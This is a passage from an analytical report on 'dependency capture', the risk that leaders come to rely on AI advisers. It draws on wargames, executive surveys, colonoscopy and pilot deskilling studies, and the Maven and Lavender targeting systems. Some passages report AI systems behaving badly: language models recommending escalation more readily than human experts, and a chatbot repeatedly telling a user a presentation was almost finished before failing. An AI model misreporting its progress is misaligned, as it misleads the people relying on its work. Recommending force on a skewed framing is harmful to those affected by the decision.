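The experiments so far concern individual aircraft and strikes. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) considers decisions closer to those a head of government faces. At a workshop for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Chivvis and Kavanagh asked experts on technology and on the region around Taiwan to work through a Chinese blockade of the island. They offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely consequences.

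The experts immediately wanted to know more about the AI system and the reasons for its recommendations, and to compare its suggestions with the views of the human experts in the room. The AI became "just another voice", and one they did not trust by default. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow decisions down, because leaders would spend time interpreting and authenticating its output.

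This counts against the idea that people defer to an AI just because it is available. But nobody at the workshop had used the assistant for years or dismissed an analyst because of it. The prime minister also treated her system as one source among several when two officials were still comparing its briefings with the cables. Asking another question has no consequences in a hypothetical crisis, but on the night of the freighter, every question gave the convoy more time to arrive.

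The participants also imagined a less healthy relationship with AI, and one compared having it at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that analysts may hesitate to contradict a system seen as all-knowing. They also worry that if the defence ministry has the money to build the best adviser, the government may hear the ministry's assumptions from a source that seems neutral. They think an AI could also help by challenging the preferred plan and widening the range of options, which is easier to arrange while people still have plans of their own.

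In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He described AI systems with different features and asked how far the officers would trust them in strategic deliberations. They trusted a system more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. He argues that this contradicts the claim that military people defer to machines uncritically.

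It does suggest that officers think about what they are trusting, but an officer can have sensible standards for trusting an AI and still end up depending on one that meets them. Lushenko also points to research in which people came to trust AI by watching others use it. A leader might come to trust a system by watching her staff rely on it, without ever testing it herself.

### Wargames with AI advice

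Wargames can test whole teams. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of exercises in which command staffs worked with AI tools. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in one complex scenario, the best of several tools drew up courses of action faster and with fewer errors than military professionals. It also reports that in the first exercise, AI sped up a staff's decisions sevenfold, doubled the number of operational problems the staff could handle, and tripled the staff's output of "valid solutions".

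These figures give a government a reason to want such tools, and a slower human staff might then fall out of use, like the prime minister's policy unit. They do not measure how often officers followed the AI, or whether the officers would have noticed a bad plan among the good ones. The organisers could have found out by slipping in a plan that sent a tanker aircraft within range of enemy missiles and counting how many staffs approved it.

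AI may also help people learn. In a November 2025 wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, novice planners worked with AI support. Small Wars Journal reports that they produced more and applied military doctrine more deeply. This would be evidence against the fear that AI always erodes skill. It would be useful to know how well the same planners performed a week later without AI.

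In other games, the AI plays the enemy. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI opponent in an Arctic crisis. The organisers were testing whether an off-the-shelf system could credibly imitate a state, and were not evaluating the attachés' decisions. If AI can do this, governments could rehearse far more crises than they can now. They might then see an AI adviser handle the 47 crises that a prime minister would need before trusting it in the next one. But if the adviser and the simulated enemy ran on the same model, the adviser might do well mainly because it was playing against itself.

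### What the advisers might recommend

Developers are already working on language-model tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and choose courses of action, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). If leaders come to depend on these tools, it will matter a great deal whether the tools tend to recommend force.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study from King's College London, three AI models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. The study also describes earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

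An earlier game had a contrasting result. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI each played the American side in a Taiwan Strait crisis in December 2023. The humans tried to coerce China and were at times aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more reactive and defensive. The games used different models and scenarios, so the contrast does not show that AI has since become more warlike. League and Dawson ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players, and write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody knows the answer to that question.

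None of this measures how much people defer to AI, since the models in the King's College simulations had no human leader to persuade. But advice on port strikes would not reveal a system's bias towards force, and an analyst could change its recommendation by describing the same two cable failures differently. If the neighbour's leader depended on AI as heavily as she did, their confrontation would resemble the King's College simulations, except that two people would formally approve the moves.

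### The missing experiment

No one seems to have run the experiment that would test dependency capture most directly. It would give senior decision makers months of accurate advice and then put them through a crisis in which the advice was wrong.

Researchers could recruit serving or recently retired officials and have them make exercise decisions several times a week for six months, followed by a simulated crisis. One group would work with an AI adviser that was almost always right, and would see that it was right. A second group's adviser would make a visible mistake every week or two. A third group would work with human analysts and first use the AI in the crisis. Everyone could check a recommendation against outside evidence, but checking would take time. In the crisis, participants would have an hour to decide, and the AI would misread a troop movement and recommend a blockade.

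The researchers would record who checked the recommendation and who rejected it. They should also ask those who rejected it to produce another plan before the hour was up, because effective authority includes the ability to replace advice. To test whether officials signed out of trust or because they lacked the means to check or replace the advice, the researchers could remove the human analysts from half of each group a month before the crisis. If officials with a flawless adviser signed even when they still had analysts to consult, habit would be the likelier explanation. If only those without analysts signed, governments could worry less about their leaders' psychology and more about cuts to their analytic staff.

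Some parts of an experiment on dependency capture already exist. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security, but those games varied what players knew about a rival's AI. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses a naval game in which a human commander receives advice from an offensive and a defensive AI adviser before each decision. Such a game would have to be extended over months. A war college would be a practical place to run it, because its students are experienced officers who stay for most of a year.

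Recruiting enough participants would be difficult, since researchers can surprise each official only once. Suppose 30 percent of officials new to the adviser would sign the bad recommendation, compared with 60 percent of those who had used it for a long time with good results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 42 people in each group. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points, they would need about 360 per group.

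Researchers would also have to give some participants good advice in the crisis. Otherwise, an official who rejected all advice once the stakes rose would seem to have good judgment, even though in a real crisis she might reject the recommendation that would have prevented a war. The model's central prediction would be wrong if officials who had received six months of flawless advice checked the bad recommendation as often as those who had just started using the adviser.

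## What leaders, officials and experts say about reliance on AI

Unlike the security experiments, surveys can reach many people who already use AI at work, including some who run organisations. However, they show only how people see their own reliance.

### Executives who trust AI more than themselves

*Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company. The survey covered 5,002 American office workers who said they used AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. The executives surveyed included vice presidents, owners and founders.

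| | People surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgment | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% | ±4.1 points |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% | ±2.4 points |
| Individual contributors | 2,952 | 16.3% | ±1.3 points |

The margins of error assume a random sample. Executives and managers gave nearly the same answer, so the important difference seems to be between people who supervise others and those who don't. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests two reasons for it: executives have to answer many questions quickly, and AI is better at writing an executive summary than at solving the specific problems ordinary employees face. If he is right about the second, both groups may be judging AI fairly by the questions they ask it. Executives would then get into trouble when they had to deal with a specific problem themselves, as happens in a crisis.

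Elliott also describes technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it into a working product quickly. The executives see what the AI did well and leave the engineers to find out what is missing. A prime minister who reads the briefing but never the cables is in much the same position as the executives.

Some possible explanations have little to do with reliance. In interviews for the study, workers worried about losing their jobs to AI, which gives them a reason not to say that its judgment is better than theirs. Elliott thinks executives mostly don't share that worry. Age may also matter, since *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that Generation Z is more sceptical of AI, and few people that young are executives yet.

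As Peck points out, the survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI's advice when a decision matters. An executive who trusts AI more than herself might still have analysts test everything it tells her. The model's prediction is that officials trust systems they rarely check. Charter's figures support only the part about trust, and only for business people.

### Surveys from software companies

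British executives seem to rely on AI even more. The research agency 3Gem surveyed 200 business leaders for Confluent, a software company. According to Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?*, 62 percent said they used AI to make most of their decisions, and 18 percent did not use it at all. Forty-six percent said they relied on it more than on their colleagues' advice, and 65 percent felt decision-making had become less collaborative. Charter surveyed only AI users. If 18 percent of American executives don't use AI either, about 27 percent of all American executives would trust it more than themselves.

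Confluent sells software that supplies companies with up-to-date data, and it argues in its report that leaders trust their gut too often and need to make faster decisions based on data. So it had a commercial interest in making AI-assisted decisions look normal. The answers may still be accurate, but that interest and the small sample are reasons to give them less weight than Charter's.

The answers are also hard to interpret. Futurism reports that 46 percent of the bosses now rely on AI more than on colleagues, while DIGIT reports that they would rely on it that way, so it is unclear whether the figure measures what they do or what they guess they would do. DIGIT adds that 83 percent feel less stressed when AI backs them up, although only 82 percent use it. Either nearly every user feels this way, the question went only to users, or some people were imagining how they would feel.

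Seventy percent said they second-guess their own judgment when AI disagrees with it. A good leader should reconsider when a well-informed adviser disagrees, so this is not worrying in itself. It becomes worrying if she has stopped asking her colleagues, because she may then settle the disagreement by asking the AI again.

SAP, which also sells business software, published an even higher figure. *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?* (Shein, 2025) reports that 74 percent of executives in SAP's survey had more confidence in AI's insights than in advice from colleagues or friends, and that 44 percent would let AI override a decision they had planned. Results for employees also differ between surveys. In one that Fair Play Talks describes, 28 percent trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3 percent of individual contributors in Charter's survey. Because the surveys differ so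 much, a comparison within one of them, such as Charter's between executives and staff, is more reliable than any single percentage.

People can also depend on AI they don't trust. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90 percent said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, played a part in decisions at their organisations, but only 66 percent trusted them. If both figures cover the whole sample, more than one in five respondents must work in an organisation where agents they don't trust help make decisions. Their situation is closer to the prime minister's than anything Charter measured, since she also had doubts when she signed.

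### Presidents and prime ministers

Heads of government seldom appear in surveys, but a few have talked about their use of AI. Before he became president of South Korea, Lee Jae-myung said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* in The Business Times. During his presidency, critics said that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine the bodies' independence. Lee replied on X that he had checked with Gemini, Google's AI, and his post caused an outcry.

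Lee seems to have used Gemini to defend a choice rather than make one, and a critic who worded the question differently might have got a different answer. Lee's earlier remark is more relevant to dependency capture, because aides may lose their skill at analysis or leave if nobody asks them for it. But looking up data is very different from making a decision, and his aides may still notice when ChatGPT's figures look wrong.

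In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. For example, he would ask what others had done or whether to think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, criticized this, warning of overconfidence in such systems and objecting that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

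Kristersson's way of using AI is probably good as long as he and his staff form the first opinion themselves. The prime minister in the freighter case also began by using AI for a second opinion, but it became her only one after her policy unit closed.

The reactions in both countries give other leaders a reason to say less about their use of AI. If leaders become more discreet as they rely on it more, their public statements will be least informative when their reliance is greatest.

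### Ninety seconds

Officials who handle emergencies tend to stress that people make the decisions. Khaleej Times' *People make the call* (2026) reports on a panel in which Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the national operations centre of the United Arab Emirates' crisis authority, said response teams often had 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones. He said technology supports the process, "but people make the call". Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the UAE and a former deputy defence minister, said that if a system recommends a wrong decision, responsibility lies with "the person who presses the button".

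Both men were describing formal authority. Whether the operators also have effective authority depends on what they can find out in 90 seconds. If their inquiries turn up the answer at a rate of one per hour, Aghion and Tirole's condition for acting without a check implies that they should follow any adviser whose proposals are worth more than about 2.4 percent of the ideal. If a separate radar can provide the answer at a rate of one per minute, the threshold rises to 60 percent. As with the strait, the condition leaves out the harm of acting on bad advice, which is enormous if the object on the screen is an airliner.

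One example from the panel suggests that operators can have real room for judgment. People tracking an incoming threat knew there were civilians below and had the option to wait, so they delayed the interception. Missile crews also find out quickly whether an interception worked and get a lot of practice in wartime, so they may keep skills that a prime minister's staff would lose.

Al Dhaheri wants command rooms in which systems filter risks, automate low-level responses and present the important decisions on a clear dashboard. People would still make those decisions, but they could not respond to a threat the software had filtered out. Balanutsa similarly warned that with the wrong metrics, "everything can look fine on the screen". He added that Ukraine had learned from hard experience that there is no time to test systems during a crisis.

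Ben Kite, a former director of UK Defence Intelligence, was more worried about the people making decisions. He said that failures in a crisis rarely come from a lack of information and that human biases get stronger under pressure. He thought AI could help, even by monitoring decision-makers for fatigue and stress. If he is right, having a human make the decision isn't enough to make it a good one.

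### How AI experts rate the danger

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compared 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years, but 20th when experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be.

Different people gave the two rankings. Everyone could name a top concern, but experts estimated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 111 claimed to know about overreliance. The study suggests that a risk may seem more prominent to people outside the field, or that the experts care about harms the severity scale doesn't fully capture. It also notes that sudden security harms may be easier to picture on that scale than gradual social changes.

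The low severity ranking is weak evidence of how dangerous captured leaders would be, because the category includes emotional attachment to chatbots and unsafe use of AI in medical emergencies. If a government started a war on bad AI advice, an expert might well count the deaths under weapons or competition between states. Even so, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. The study notes that the experts specialize in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than most. Only 12 of the experts said they worked in government, so few can have seen a minister use an AI adviser.

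The experts' written comments come closer to describing dependency capture. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and is extremely hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. Another observed that because generative AI is nearly accurate, people gradually stop being suspicious of it, though it can still make very large errors. A third feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that nobody could turn them off to find a fault. These comments show that other people find the mechanism plausible, but they are weak evidence that it happens, because the experts were explaining their ratings, not reporting observations.

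### What voters think of a dependent government

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people in Britain react to the idea of their government becoming too dependent on AI. The 1,198 participants read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions human officials did the work, while others had AI doing routine tasks and listed the benefits. Some of the AI descriptions also included a drawback, one of which was that the government could become too dependent on AI and lose human expertise.

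On a seven-point scale, average trust in government rose from 3.21 with human officials to 3.71 when people read only about AI's benefits. The feeling that the country was losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When people also read about dependency, that feeling reached 5.43, and trust fell below its level with human officials. The share of people who scored above the middle of the scale on loss of control was 45.4 percent with human officials and 81.6 percent when the description included dependency.

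The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because nobody read a paragraph about the drawbacks of human officials, such as backlogs or arbitrary decisions. Comparing the two AI descriptions gives a better estimate of the effect of mentioning dependency. The extra paragraph raised the sense of lost control by about 0.9 points, which is still a large effect.

Wuttke and his co-authors fear a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains hide long-term risks. The first effect may matter more for dependency capture. While voters see mainly the benefits, they trust a government more for relying on AI, so they are unlikely to warn it in time. Once the government is dependent, it has a reason to hide that from voters. A prime minister whose government could no longer work without its AI system would probably tell voters that people still make the decisions.

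### Sincere mistakes

A leader who says she doesn't rely on AI may be hiding her use of it, or she may believe what she says. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 working American adults for the software company WalkMe, in which 32.5 percent admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7 percent a year earlier. The drop could mean that fewer people did this or that fewer admitted it. Anonymous questionnaires can make people more candid, but people who are sincerely mistaken about their reliance on AI will still give wrong answers.

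In the 17th century, the philosopher John Locke imagined people carrying a sleeping man into a room with someone he longs to talk to, then locking the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. If asked, he would truthfully say that he wanted to stay, unaware that he could not leave.

A leader who agrees with her AI adviser could make the same mistake. Suppose she has accepted its last 100 recommendations, 98 because she agreed and two because she had no time to argue. She will remember making 100 decisions. Her agreement with the 98 doesn't show whether she could have refused them, and she may remember the other two as ordinary compromises. Her confidence is also a poor guide. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026) describes an experiment in which using AI made people more confident even though half of its answers were wrong.

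Detecting capture therefore requires a test of behaviour, because a question about trust can identify the wrong person. A finance minister might say that she trusts AI more than her own judgment about epidemics, but have epidemiologists who would stop her from acting on a bad forecast. On the night of the freighter, the prime minister might have said that she trusted her own judgment over the system, and she signed anyway. Charter's question would have counted only the finance minister as trusting AI over herself.

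## What happens to judgment and skill where AI advice is in daily use

Among doctors and pilots, researchers have tested behaviour directly by watching experienced people work with the machine switched off.

Daily use of AI could reduce people's skill, how much they check the AI's work, or their authority over decisions, and evidence that one has declined is not evidence that the others have. An analyst who has lost skill may still check every briefing but find few of the mistakes. A minister whose analysts are skilled and careful has still lost effective authority if nobody has time to write an alternative to the system's plan.

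### Doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in two periods, about three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

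Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The unadjusted odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were about 0.73 times the odds before. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the ratio was 0.69, so these differences do not explain the drop.

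Something other than lost skill might explain the drop in detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, or make clear how patients came to be in the later group. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation. If the clinics were busier in winter and the doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

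The drop may also have mattered less to patients than it seems. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. But both are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a real decline in detection.

In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The prime minister's government did not meet this demanding condition. It reallocated skill when it moved two officials from the cables to other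 work, but it preserved none of the skills it would need if the AI was absent or wrong.

In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors stress that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. They also raise the possibility that trials comparing AI-assisted with unaided examinations exaggerate the software's benefit, because doctors who have used it may have become worse at working unaided. A government could make the same mistake by comparing its AI adviser with a policy unit it has neglected.

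*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

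| Pedersen and colleagues | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after the AI. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, because those with the lowest detection rates did few of the later examinations.

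The results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never did better with the AI. If they paid it little attention, they had no reason to lose skill. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

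A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed one centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, so doctors switched between working with and without it, as in Poland. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it got better. They might have improved even more without AI, since people tend to get better at a task over three years. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), the researchers say that studies of the question differ too much to allow definite conclusions.

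Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish figures alone did. But a temporary loss could still matter in a crisis. If a prime minister's AI system fails on the night of the freighter, she will need her staff's skills within the hour and can't wait several months for those skills to return through work without AI.

Even if the Polish result is taken at face value, the doctors lost skill but kept full authority over what to examine and remove, so they weren't captured. If the prime minister's staff lost skill in the same proportion, they would catch 63 percent of the system's errors instead of 80 percent. In the earlier example, a crisis check remains worthwhile unless that rate falls below 25 percent. The study also didn't test whether the doctors noticed polyps that the AI had missed.

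### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with reliable automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

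The 16 pilots could still steer by hand, though only two of them ever practised flying without the autopilot and the display that shows a pilot where to steer. Without these aids, they strayed off course on one of 48 assigned courses while arriving at the airport, compared with none when the autopilot was on. Speed errors rose from 8 to 15 percent and altitude errors from 2 to 10 percent, but with so few pilots these differences were not statistically significant. The pilots struggled more when they had to break off a landing, which gives a crew a lot to do at once, and they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

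The pilots then had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the computer. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of them could tune a beacon correctly, but the group missed five of its 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. Earlier, when they flew by hand while the computer tracked the route, their altitude errors on arrival averaged between 700 and 1,000 feet. Those smaller errors may have come from imprecise hand-flying, but the larger ones probably occurred because the pilots had lost track of what came next.

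Casner and his colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and gave the pilots faulty readings. They report that the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with this kind of task, and with navigation, than with steering. This test comes closer than any other skill study described here to measuring whether people can catch a machine's mistakes. That ability matters more for dependency capture than the ability to do the machine's job.

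About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that people who stop checking a machine also lose the skill to check it. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and pilots who were already poor at navigation may have found supervising it duller.

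The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them years earlier. An older study, which Casner and colleagues describe, did follow pilots over time. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. However, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown landing approach and concluded that automation does erode fine motor skills.

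A prime minister's equivalent of steering might be chairing a meeting or speaking to the press, and she would probably stay good at both. Her equivalent of navigation is knowing which ally to call before the convoy arrives and what the neighbour did the last time someone closed the strait. If politicians are like these pilots, the public could watch her perform well for years and not notice that she had lost this knowledge. Aviation, at least, bars pilots who have not flown on instruments for six months from doing so again until they have regained their proficiency.

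Rules about supervision seem to help less. Crews' minds wandered even though standard procedure already tells them to check the computer's calculations against their own. Some software tries to keep people thinking by asking them questions before or after they see the AI's advice. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) worries that users will learn to click through such prompts or think critically only when the software tells them to. He has no data on whether this happens, and he notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session.

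### A hundred times faster

The American military's Maven Smart System combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, units such as the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. With 20 people, they performed about as well as the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets, which needed more than 2,000 support staff.

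The reduction from 2,000 people to 20 therefore compares two organisations in different periods, not one office before and after Maven. Other technology also improved between those periods. The figures do not show that the 20 know less than their predecessors did, but they do suggest that far fewer people could now notice if something is wrong.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues write that senior commanders received in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and that AI was key to how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

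If a targeting process that once took ten hours becomes 100 times faster, all of it takes six minutes, including any human review. The formal review may always have taken less than six minutes, with the rest of the time spent collecting and moving data. But an officer who had doubts used to have hours to act on them.

Volume shortens reviews too. Suppose one officer spends eight hours a day reviewing targets, and that her inquiries would uncover a mistake at a rate of h per minute. If she spends t minutes on each target, the share of mistakes she catches is

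1 − e^(−ht).

Suppose h is one in ten. With 50 targets a day, she has 9.6 minutes for each and catches about 62 percent of the mistakes. With 500, she has 58 seconds for each and catches about 9 percent. If 5 percent of the proposed targets are wrong, she misses about one wrong target a day when there are 50 targets and about 23 when there are 500. A tenfold increase in targets therefore produces a more than twentyfold increase in undetected mistakes, even though she must approve every strike and can reject any of them.

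Such an officer checks less because she has less time, not because she has become less skilled or more trusting. Her superiors could fix this by assigning nine more officers. They could also give her more time for doubtful cases by using some of the hours that Maven saves staff in gathering data. The reports about Iran do not establish how long officers looked at each target, so the calculation shows only how a review could shrink while the approval procedure stayed the same.

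The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that, at the start of that war, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic and within hours launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of its tools. Central Command used the company's model, Claude, for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The administration said it would need six months to phase Claude out, partly because contractors such as Palantir had built it into their own products.

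Trump could ban Claude, but the military could not immediately stop using it, or at least preferred not to try on the day of an attack. The Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI and xAI to use their models in classified work, but AI experts expected the switch from Claude to take months. This shows a loss of practical control over a supplier, not that Trump had lost the ability to decide whether to attack Iran, and nothing in the report suggests that Claude influenced that decision.

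### Who chose the targets in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. If so, they were approving the system's recommendations with almost no review.

Kahn and colleagues believe those reports were probably wrong. Citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that Israeli commanders decided what level of confidence to accept under their rules of engagement, and that the use of Lavender reflected that decision rather than deference to the machine.

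Suppose a system scores people by how likely they are to be combatants, and a commander chooses the score above which someone becomes a target. A strict threshold produces 1,000 targets, of whom 10 percent are civilians, and a looser one produces 3,000, of whom 25 percent are civilians. If she chooses the looser threshold, she adds 650 civilians to the list, even if her operators follow their instructions perfectly. Calling this automation bias would blame the operators' psychology for her decision.

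But both accounts could be partly true. A commander can set a loose threshold and also leave her operators only seconds to review each name. Choosing the threshold gives her effective authority only if she knows roughly how many civilians it will put on the list. If her only estimate came from the system itself, or from a test under different conditions, she would be choosing a threshold without knowing its effect.

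If the early reports were right, Lavender is an example of people checking too little, but if Kahn and colleagues are right, it mainly shows commanders exercising their authority, and the moral objection is to what they chose. Neither account shows that anybody lost skill. Kahn and colleagues hedge their conclusion and don't investigate the matter themselves. Records of how long operators spent on each target, and how many targets they rejected for reasons of their own, would help settle the dispute.

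### What conversations reveal

Militaries keep most of their records secret, but AI companies can study how people use their chatbots. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could lead the user to form a distorted view of reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

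A severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in only about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users also tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others, so a company that trained its model mainly on user approval might make the problem worse.

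These are rates per conversation. Someone who has five conversations a day has more than 1,800 a year, and at the average rate would have at least one with a severe potential for distorted beliefs. The cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, though. The study also measured potential, as judged by an AI classifier, and had little data on what users did after their conversations.

The larger problem for studying dependency capture is that these definitions leave out the effects of accurate advice. If the prime minister received 1,000 accurate briefings, agreed with all of them and lost the means to question the next one, none of those conversations would necessarily count as distorting. The study therefore provides some evidence about impaired judgment, but very little about whether people check the AI's advice less or could still decide without it.

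### Users who carry on after failures

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied fewer people much more closely. In the spring and early summer of 2025, they followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, asking them to record their experiences and interviewing them for about two hours at home or at work. Google funded the study, and several of the researchers work there.

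Many participants felt that AI had made them more capable, and even serious failures did little to change how these people used it. A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. She repeatedly got messages that it was almost finished, but the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student got investment advice based on an invented figure and noticed only after a long exchange. He was not put off either, saying that his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

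Beacock and colleagues saw users' enthusiasm surge early and then persist despite the machine's errors. This challenges the common view that people come to trust a machine gradually as it performs well, and use it less when it fails. The researchers think users were judging themselves more than the machine, by asking whether they felt more capable with it. These users carried on even though they knew the machine was often wrong, unlike the leader in the simple model of checking, who relaxes because she thinks the adviser is rarely wrong.

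People can keep using an adviser without accepting its next answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the students and other adults became harder to persuade after they saw an AI make mistakes, but they could not choose whether to keep it. A minister could become suspicious of every forecast and still open the system each morning because it saves her three hours. Her reliance is appropriate if she checks what it tells her. The medical student was slow to notice the false figure, which suggests that some users check less than they should, but Beacock and colleagues did not measure how often people checked.

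The sample also limits the result. It included only people who used AI every day, so anyone who had given it up after a bad experience was missing. A study of people who still gamble would similarly find that losses rarely make people stop. Still, field research on experts is consistent with Beacock's interviews. De Jong describes a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system over time even though they recognised its imperfections.

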